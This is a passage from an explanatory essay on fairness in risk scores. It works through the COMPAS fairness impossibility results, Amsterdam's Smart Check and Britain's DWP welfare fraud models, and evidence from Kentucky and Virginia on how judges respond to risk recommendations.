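The second factor is the false discovery rate divided by the hit rate. If two groups have the same h and the same c but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here are two invented groups for whom the score works equally well, with a hit rate of 60 per cent and 60 per cent of the rearrested people caught:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
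|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 400 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 300 | 240 |
| All flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 160 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The identity also shows where the gap in Broward County came from. The Black false positive rate was 1.91 times the white one, and that ratio is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63. COMPAS also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested than of the white defendants who were, which contributes 1.38. Its slightly higher hit rate for Black defendants lowers the ratio, contributing 0.85.

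Northpointe could have closed the gap in false positive rates only by giving up something else. If it had kept the hit rate at 59 per cent for both races and lowered the Black false positive rate to 23 per cent, COMPAS would have missed about 68 per cent of the Black defendants who were rearrested, instead of 28 per cent. Chouldechova thinks it may be better to let the hit rates differ, for instance with a separate cutoff for each group. From the published counts, it looks roughly feasible for separate cutoffs to give both races a false positive rate of 30 per cent and catch 57 per cent of the people of each race who were rearrested. The hit rates would then be 67 per cent for Black defendants and 55 per cent for white defendants.

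### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity applies to a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within each group, in the same sense as for the parole tables.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
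- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

If a score isn't calibrated, a judge has a reason to read it differently depending on the defendant's race. Without balance, people who behave identically get different scores on average because of their group. According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Under perfect prediction, everyone gets 0 or 1 and all the averages match. Giving everyone the base rate as their score also meets the conditions when base rates are equal, but such a score is useless. The theorem applies whether a computer or a person assigns the scores.

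Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. They did not say which condition to give up.

The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but it doesn't imply, as people often assume, that every improvement on one measure must worsen another. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) corrects another common misreading by explaining that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. This is possible because calibration is a property of the score, while error rates also depend on where officials set the cutoffs.

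A recent result gives the size of the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, take any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole and measure how far it is from being calibrated within groups and from being balanced between them. Suitably weighted, the two add up to a fixed total:

miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × (share of group A among people with the outcome − share of group A among people without it)

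The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 if the person was rearrested and 0 if not. The bracket depends only on the population, so only better prediction can reduce the total. Here the bracket is about 0.12, because Black defendants were 66 per cent of the people rearrested in the table above and 55 per cent of the others. Giving all these defendants the same score would produce an MSE of 0.249. Using only the COMPAS flag, and giving flagged and unflagged defendants the rearrest rate of their own category, produces 0.226. The flag therefore reduces the total by only 9 per cent.

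Elzayn and Goldin found that applying standard fairness corrections to the COMPAS data tended to reduce one kind of unfairness and increase another. The corrections also tended to make predictions less accurate, which increased total unfairness. But this total can be misleading as a measure of fairness, because unfairness in opposite directions cancels out. It can also fall while the gap in false positive rates grows, whereas giving everyone the same score eliminates that gap.

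The conflict partly depends on predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin give an example where the outcome can take any value between 0 and 1. In it, an imperfect score is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups have different averages. A welfare agency that predicts the size of an overpayment might be able to do something similar, but the example needs rather special conditions.

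*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. It shows that if people's behaviour responds to the rule used to judge them, a rule can exist that gives both groups the same error rates and the same hit rate. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect rule can do this only if the groups end up with equal base rates. The proof applies to a model, and finding such a rule for bail would require knowing how each group responds to the threat of detention. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a score is fair. It also proves that as base rates move further apart, a score has to give up more fairness for the same predictive power.

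### One cutoff for everyone

The mathematics doesn't determine which measure to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that officials should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cutoff to everybody. Detaining someone is worthwhile if their probability of violence is greater than the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a violent crime. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should therefore use a cutoff of 25 per cent. Under a single cutoff, people with the same level of risk are treated the same way, whatever their race.

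Equal false positive rates would require different risk cutoffs, about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants in the Broward data. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print the two cutoffs the other way round, which would widen the gap in false positive rates.) White defendants at 20 per cent risk would go to jail, while Black defendants at 30 per cent would go home. Since most violence happens between people who know each other, the extra victims would mostly be Black.

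Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the effects of a fairness rule using data on 3,377 Broward defendants and a new model of violent rearrest. A single cutoff that detained the riskiest 30 per cent would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones. Among people not later arrested for violence, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white ones. A rule that equalised these two rates, while still detaining 30 per cent overall, would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 per cent, and 14 per cent of the people detained would be in jail only because of the rule.

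Another problem with judging fairness by false positive rates is that they can change when nobody's treatment has improved. Suppose Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black people for minor drug offences, all of whom got low scores and stayed out of trouble afterwards. The Black false positive rate would fall from 45 to 29 per cent, because the same 805 wrong flags would be spread over more people. Making the score less accurate can also equalise the rates. When Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually blurred their estimates for Black defendants, the two false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

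The argument for a single cutoff assumes that detaining any defendant does the same amount of harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detaining Black defendants may do more social harm, which could justify different cutoffs. The argument also assumes that the score is a good estimate of risk, but a calibrated score can be a poor one. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their incomes. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated by race, yet the bank would turn away many creditworthy Black people who live in poor areas.

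This assumption does not hold for COMPAS scores given to women. In Broward, women with a score of 7 were rearrested about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single cutoff at 7 would detain women who were less risky than some of the men it released. Anyone who accepts the argument for a single cutoff should therefore want the score to take sex into account, as Wisconsin's version of COMPAS did in *State v. Loomis*.

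### Error rates first

Others focus on people who are wrongly detained. Kleinberg and colleagues write that people who would have stayed out of trouble have "done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova shows that if a high score adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white people who do not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a penalty of twelve extra months, the Broward figures give a difference of about two and a half months. The gap also extends beyond people with long records. After adjustment for age, sex, past offences and type of charge, the odds of a high score were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants who were not rearrested as for white ones.

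The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that hit rates are relevant to what a judge should believe, while error rates are relevant to what the judge should do. The distinction is helpful because even a correct belief about risk doesn't settle who should bear the harm from mistakes.

The philosopher Brian Hedden answered this position in 2021 with an example about coins, given here with invented numbers. In room A, 60 people hold coins that land heads 75 per cent of the time and 40 hold coins that land heads 25 per cent of the time. Room B has 40 of the first kind and 60 of the second. Every coin has its true chance of heads printed on it, and a forecaster predicts heads only for the 75 per cent coins. On average, 45 people in room A get tails, and the forecaster wrongly predicted heads for 15 of them, or 33 per cent. In room B, 55 people get tails, and the forecaster was wrong about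 10 of them, or 18 per cent. The forecaster treated everybody with the same kind of coin identically and used all the available information, so it is hard to see how anyone was wronged. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

I̶t seems right that unequal error rates alone do not prove unfairness.

But a defendant's score, unlike the chance printed on a coin, is inexact, and injustice helped produce it. The gap in error rates also correctly describes who is harmed by the mistakes, which is a reason to make them less harmful. A court could detain fewer people, or supervise them at home. Flagging only scores of 8 and above cuts the gap in false positive rates from about 20 percentage points to 9, though the ratio between the rates rises. But the score then misses 62 per cent of the Black defendants who are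 rearrested and 80 per cent of the white ones.

### Distorted base rates

Another objection is that the base rates themselves are wrong, because they count arrests instead of crimes. Chouldechova raises this as the main limitation of her analysis, noting that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015.

How plausible this is depends on which outcome is measured. For arrests of any kind, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If both groups had reoffended equally often, police would have had to catch Black reoffenders 1.3 times as often as white ones. That is quite plausible for minor drug offences. For violent arrests, the rates were 21 and 12 per cent, so the ratio would have to be 1.75, and the 16-state data on violent incidents suggest the opposite.

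The objection applies to both ProPublica's measures and Northpointe's, and choosing between them would not fix the labels. If police miss more white reoffenders, the recorded hit rate for white defendants is too low, and some of the white people counted as correctly left unflagged are reoffenders whom the score failed to flag.

### Does COMPAS predict well?

A score can be fair between groups and still be too inaccurate to justify jailing anyone. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly 63.6 per cent of the time with the three risk levels and 66.4 per cent with the full scale. Northpointe's own study had reported 68 per cent, just under the 70 per cent the company called satisfactory. Flores and colleagues got 71 per cent from a different sample of the same data. Only 20 per cent of the people flagged as likely to commit a violent offence were arrested for one within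 two years.

At ProPublica's cutoff, the general COMPAS score correctly predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested in about 65 per cent of 7,214 cases. Assuming that nobody would be rearrested would have been correct in about 55 per cent, so COMPAS made 23 per cent fewer errors than that assumption. The early parole tables reduced errors by an average of 16 per cent on the same measure.

Even this is probably too generous, because the data are flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that the two-year files left out people who could not be followed for two years, but only if they had not been rearrested. Someone scored in late 2014 could therefore be in the files only as a recidivist, which inflated the base rates. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, since each is calculated within one outcome group, but the hit rates are too high.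 ProPublica's main finding is therefore less affected than the figures its critics relied on. If the true base rate were 36 per cent instead of 45, and the error rates stayed the same, COMPAS would remove only about 5 per cent of the errors at this cutoff.

The records also had smaller faults. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases found that it had matched 3.75 per cent of them wrongly.

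In their 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people recruited online to read short descriptions of Broward defendants and predict who would be rearrested. The participants' pooled answers were right 67 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and number of past convictions also reached 67 per cent.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the study had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of these measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. It also said that the study lacked an independent sample. The correction about inputs makes the result less surprising without making COMPAS look any better. A formula tested only on Broward data might well do worse elsewhere, as Sanders found with federal prisoners in the 1930s.

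Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem published a stronger reply in 2020. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each guess whether it was right, but judges rarely get feedback so quickly. Without this feedback, people did worse than the algorithms, especially when the outcome was rare. The comparison with lay people is therefore little evidence about judges, but this doesn't affect the result for the two-variable formula.

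Other short models do about as well. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues used a computer to search the Broward data for the best short list of rules. The resulting list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model of violent rearrest on the county's data. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS, and adding race did not improve it.

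If a few facts predict as well as COMPAS, its secret formula gives the courts no extra accuracy. The secrecy may also hide mistakes. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated. A defendant who knew that the score depended on age and past convictions could quickly check both.

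## Fairness tests on welfare fraud models in Amsterdam and Britain

Northpointe and ProPublica argued over fairness measures when Broward County was already using COMPAS. Amsterdam chose its measure while it was still building Smart Check, its welfare score, and then let journalists test how well the choice had worked.

### Smart Check's design

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and, if it looks suspicious, passes it to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real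 problems in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. For each input, a separate curve shows how much each value raises or lowers the score, and the model adds up these amounts. An official can therefore see why an application scored highly, which is hard with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees.

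Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the model in a public register of algorithms, one employee then decided whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, ruled on the application.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted its staff could interpret differently. More than half the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

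A 15-member council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded Amsterdam to drop some of the model's inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

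| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model looks harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of the four measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. A larger share of the Dutch people it flagged were flagged wrongly.

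The base rates can be calculated from the last two rows of the table. Both rows count the same wrongly flagged people, but the third divides them by the whole group and the fourth by those who were not investigation-worthy. Dividing the third row by the fourth therefore gives the share who were not investigation-worthy, which is 40.3 per cent of non-Dutch and 53.0 per cent of Dutch applicants. The base rate is the share who were investigation-worthy, about 60 per cent of non-Dutch and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants.

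Chouldechova's identity should then reproduce the false positive rates. It needs the share of investigation-worthy people whom the model caught, which is (53.04 − 17.68)/59.71, or 59.2 per cent, for non-Dutch applicants and 44.4 per cent for Dutch ones:

Non-Dutch: 0.5971/0.4029 × 0.3333/0.6667 × 0.592 = 0.439

Dutch: 0.4702/0.5298 × 0.3960/0.6040 × 0.444 = 0.258

Both match the table, apart from rounding. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants was 1.70 times the rate for Dutch applicants. That ratio is the product of three factors: 1.67 from the difference in base rates, 1.33 from the larger share of non-Dutch cases caught, and 0.76 from the higher hit rate for non-Dutch applicants. The pattern is much the same as in Broward County.

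Base rates of 60 and 47 per cent can't describe ordinary applicants if caseworkers flagged only 7 per cent. They seem to describe the training data, which consisted of people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate. These figures don't show whether non-Dutch applicants in general were more often worth investigating.

### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise the third measure, the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. Unnecessary investigations do harm, and the city wanted each group to bear that harm equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as measuring the model's efficiency and overlooking the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

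The third measure is also easier to calculate, because an agency needs to check only the people it flagged. For the false positive rate, it must also know how many of the people it did not flag were innocent.

The weakness of the city's measure is that a group with proportionally fewer innocent members can have a low share of people wrongly flagged even if the model flags many of those innocent members. In the table, the figure for non-Dutch applicants is 1.29 times the Dutch figure on the city's measure, but 1.70 times on the false positive rate. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70 per cent, the model would still have flagged 34 per cent of innocent non-Dutch applicants, against 26 per cent of innocent Dutch ones.

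When the city tried the model in 2022 on applications from the previous year, it found a serious problem even by the city's own measure. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

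### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to fix the nationality gap by changing how much each training case counted. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy Western applicants and to non-Western applicants who were not investigation-worthy, and less weight to everyone else. The standard version of this technique picks weights that give both groups the same base rate. Here is how that would work with 1,000 people in each group and base rates of 60 and 47 per cent:

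| | Non-Western | Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 600 × 0.89 = 535 | 470 × 1.14 = 535 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 400 × 1.16 = 465 | 530 × 0.88 = 465 |

After reweighting, nationality no longer helps predict the label, so the model gains less from using other inputs as proxies for nationality. The city needs nationality data to train the model but not to score new applicants.

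In the city's tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The model also seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The register entry told the public that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. (The entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists this as an advantage, although it marks the algorithm as out of use.)

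The repair widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility theorem doesn't go that far, but it is fair to expect them here because reweighting adds no information that could make the model more accurate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could still hide unequal treatment of, for example, migrant women.

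### The 2023 pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications over about three months in 2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

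Project staff wanted another year or so to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought this was "a bit like no decision".

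The cutoff probably explains most of the extra investigations. Suppose half the training cases were investigation-worthy, but only 7 per cent of ordinary applications are. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. For an ordinary applicant, multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives about 0.1 to 1, or a probability of 9 per cent. To flag only applications with at least a 56 per cent chance of being investigation-worthy, the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94. These numbers are rough because the 7 per cent comes from caseworkers' decisions, but the cutoff was clearly too low.

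Raising the cutoff would have been easy, but the reversal is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed between the test and the pilot. The test applications dated from April 2021 to March 2022, during the pandemic, and the pilot took place more than a year later. A correction that suited the first group could have gone too far for the second. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

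Subjective labels could have produced the reversal even if the applicants and the model had not changed. A flag counted as wrong when an investigator disagreed with it. If investigators in the pilot dismissed flags on Dutch applicants more readily than investigators in the earlier test did, the model would look biased against Dutch people. Investigators might have judged flags more or less strictly in the pilot because their reviews had consequences for applicants, unlike the reviews in the earlier test.

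Chance is another possible explanation. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Chance may also have affected the original finding. The smallest group that would produce all four non-Dutch percentages in the table above is 345 people, 61 of them wrongly flagged. If the group was that small, the margin of error on the wrongly flagged share of 17.68 per cent is about 4 points, as large as the gap with Dutch applicants. The city would then have been partly correcting for noise, and its correction would probably overshoot on new data. But the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities was much larger, so noise is unlikely to be the full explanation.

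Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned the totals. It couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data, which makes it even harder to choose among these explanations.

### Britain's two ratios

In July 2025, under pressure from a parliamentary committee, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a fairness assessment of its Universal Credit advances model, covering the year to March 2025. DWP compared groups on how often the model referred their requests to staff and how often staff then refused those requests (the hit rate). Both figures are ratios to the largest comparable group. The last column multiplies them to give the relative number of refusals per request scored.

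| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Hit rate | Refusals per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
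| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

DWP treats it as a good sign when the two ratios move in the same direction. If the model refers a group more often and staff also refuse a larger share of that group's referred claims, DWP concludes that the extra referrals reflect more fraud. It was satisfied with the results for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness. For claimants over 45 the ratios moved in opposite directions, and DWP conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". It also promised to reduce the nationality gap by retraining the model. Overall, it found "minimal concerns" and kept the model running.

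DWP adds that a high ratio does not mean a group commits more fraud, because fraudsters lie about who they are. This is reasonable, especially for the oldest group, which made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. But honest claimants who resemble these false identities still get the extra checks.

The same-direction test is too easy to pass. The model referred couples almost as often as single people, but staff refused only about a quarter as many of those referrals. This suggests the model referred many couples for little reason, yet DWP counted the result as good because both ratios of couples to single people were below 1.

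Amsterdam's first model would have passed DWP's test because both its flag rate and its hit rate were higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, by factors of 1.53 and 1.10. The British model would fail Amsterdam's test. Its hit rates for UK and non-UK nationals are nearly equal, so the share of non-UK nationals wrongly referred must be at least 2.27 times the share of UK nationals. The difference in approach is partly justified, because a wrong flag in Britain typically delayed a payment by a day, while one in Amsterdam could lead to a home visit, so spreading wrong flags evenly across groups mattered more there.

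### What equal hit rates can hide

Nearly equal hit rates seem to show that the model holds UK and non-UK nationals to the same standard. They don't, because a hit rate is an average over everyone flagged, and the standard depends on the least risky person flagged. In this invented example, the model refers the requests marked "yes":

| Group | Requests | Chance of fraud | Referred | Frauds found |
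|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nationals | 100 | 30% | Yes | 30 |
| UK nationals | 100 | 20% | No | – |
| Non-UK nationals | 50 | 50% | Yes | 25 |
| Non-UK nationals | 50 | 10% | Yes | 5 |

The hit rate is 30 per cent for both groups, but the model refers non-UK nationals with a 10 per cent risk and doesn't refer UK nationals with a 20 per cent risk. Conversely, a single cutoff at 15 per cent would treat everyone alike but produce hit rates of 25 per cent for UK nationals and 50 per cent for non-UK nationals. The low hit rate for people aged 55 to 65 is therefore a good reason to suspect that the model overstates their risk, but it isn't proof. A better test would compare refusal rates among people with the same score, particularly just above the cutoff.

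The result of any such test also depends on which requests staff refuse. DWP counts a request as fraudulent when an official declines it, without a court or a later investigation confirming the fraud. The claimant may apply again, and the underlying benefit claim can continue. Suppose the model refers 100 UK nationals, 30 of them fraudsters, and 100 non-UK nationals, 20 of them fraudsters. If staff catch every fraudster but also refuse 10 honest non-UK nationals, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to verify, both hit rates will be 30 per cent. Hiding the model's rating from staff doesn't prevent this, since they still see the claimant's details. The model also learns from past decisions on advances, so a pattern of wrongly refusing non-UK nationals would affect its training as well as the test.

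### The characteristics DWP could not test

Age was the only protected characteristic in the assessment, because DWP can calculate it from a date of birth. Data on most other protected characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, come from an optional questionnaire. DWP uses the answers only if at least 70 per cent of the relevant claimants responded, and the response rate among people flagged by the model was lower than that.

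The rule has a sound basis. If 70 per cent answer and a fifth of them belong to a minority, the minority's true share could be anything from 14 to 44 per cent, depending on how many of those who didn't answer belong to it. Fewer answers would widen the range. But DWP could survey a random sample of flagged claimants and follow up those who don't reply. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's warning that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

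DWP expected to do better when Schofield told Parliament, in an earlier letter, that the department was using three protected characteristics and adding more. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis. The 2025 assessment treats nationality as unprotected, which is odd because the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race.

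DWP also keeps the scale of the model's use secret, but the referral ratios between age groups put an upper limit on it. If the model referred the oldest claimants 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, it referred at most about 2 per cent of the younger group, even if it referred every one of the oldest. The younger group is the largest, so the other age ratios imply that the model referred no more than about 4 per cent of all claimants in the analysis. If DWP measured its claimed 2.9-fold improvement against a representative sample, the model finds at most about 12 per cent of the fraud.

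### After the 2025 assessment

Trendall reported in April 2026 that DWP would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP's July letter on that assessment became public on 3 September.

In August, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage, partly because classified evidence showed that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. But a model that leaves out nationality can still use proxies for it, as the insurance cases show, and this one referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. EU citizens may have fared better than other foreigners, but DWP's published ratios don't separate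 the two groups.

In October a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true, since the advances model sends requests to staff for a check before payment, but the reply contained none of the figures.

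## How judges and caseworkers use risk scores

Agencies often defend a score by saying that a person makes the final decision. After Obermeyer's team showed that a score led hospitals to pass over sick Black patients, the company behind it replied that the score was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients (Albright 2024, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

Reviewing a risk score's flags makes them more accurate only if officials overturn a larger share of the wrong flags than of the correct ones. Suppose a score flags 100 people, half of them wrongly. An official who overturns 30 per cent of both the wrong and the correct flags leaves 35 of each, so 50 per cent of the remaining flags are correct, as before. An official who overturns 20 wrong flags and 5 correct ones leaves 30 wrong and 45 correct, which raises the share to 60 per cent. Neither official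 can help people the score missed if officials see only flagged cases.

### From score to decision

Officials often see a much cruder measure than a probability. In Kentucky, between 2011 and 2013, a court employee interviewed each arrested person and added up points from 12 questions. Having another case pending added 7 points, and a past violent conviction added 1 (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). The total ran from 0 to 24, but the employee phoned a judge and reported only "low", "moderate" or "high". The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use, draws on age and criminal history. It gives judges a six-level score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

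Choosing which action to recommend for each score is then a policy decision. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14 points, about 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been granting such release in only 32 per cent of cases, and Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched their existing practice. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports that local officials choose the recommendations for the PSA. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

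Overriding a recommendation can be very easy. A Kentucky judge only had to say a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". Virginia's judges have to justify in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines. But the ordinary jail sentence still counts as within the guidelines when the risk score recommends an alternative to jail, so a judge can ignore the score without explaining why.

The last step is the cost to the official of being wrong. If a judge releases someone who commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but a needless detention stays hidden. Albright's model has the judge demand money bail when

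chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detaining

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and a release that goes wrong is ten times as bad for the judge as detaining someone. The judge will demand money from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 5 per cent. If a recommendation to release removes 60 per cent of the blame for a release that goes wrong, the threshold rises to 12.5 per cent, and the judge releases more people without having learned anything new about them.

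### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky allowed a test of this theory because judges could already get the risk levels before the law added recommendations in June 2011. If recommendations matter only as information, adding them should have changed nothing. Albright compared defendants just below the 14-point cutoff with those just above it, before and after the law. The revised version of the paper, Albright (2025), estimates that release without money bail rose by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cutoff.

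One complication is that the law also told judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80 per cent of cases, and the 30 to 40 per cent estimate allows for the rest. A simpler check is to look at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 per cent. Judges' ability to shift blame explains this rise better than new information about risk does.

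In a 2018 study of more than a million Kentucky cases, Megan Stevenson found that the law changed bail-setting considerably but raised releases only a little, since many defendants could have paid bail anyway or stayed in jail for other reasons. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Over the following years, judges gradually returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. In Travis County, Texas, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that detention fell by 8.5 per cent when the county introduced a risk score, but the effect disappeared within two months.

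Kentucky's recommendation also helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimates that it raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get such a release. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores.

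Most of this came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by three-quarters. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with two invented counties of 100 defendants each:

| | County 1 | County 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 95 | 50 |
| Black defendants | 5 | 50 |
| Rise in lenient bail, for everyone | 20 points | 5 points |

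Both judges treat Black and white defendants identically, so checking each judge for bias would find nothing, but the average gain is 14.8 points for white defendants and 6.4 for Black defendants. The 2025 version has no section on race, so these figures deserve a little more caution than the main result. But Stevenson's study points the same way, as it found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends between regions.

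### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or shorter sentences. From July 2002, a worksheet scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences on their risk of another felony conviction. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, the cover sheet had a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges could find the score itself further back.

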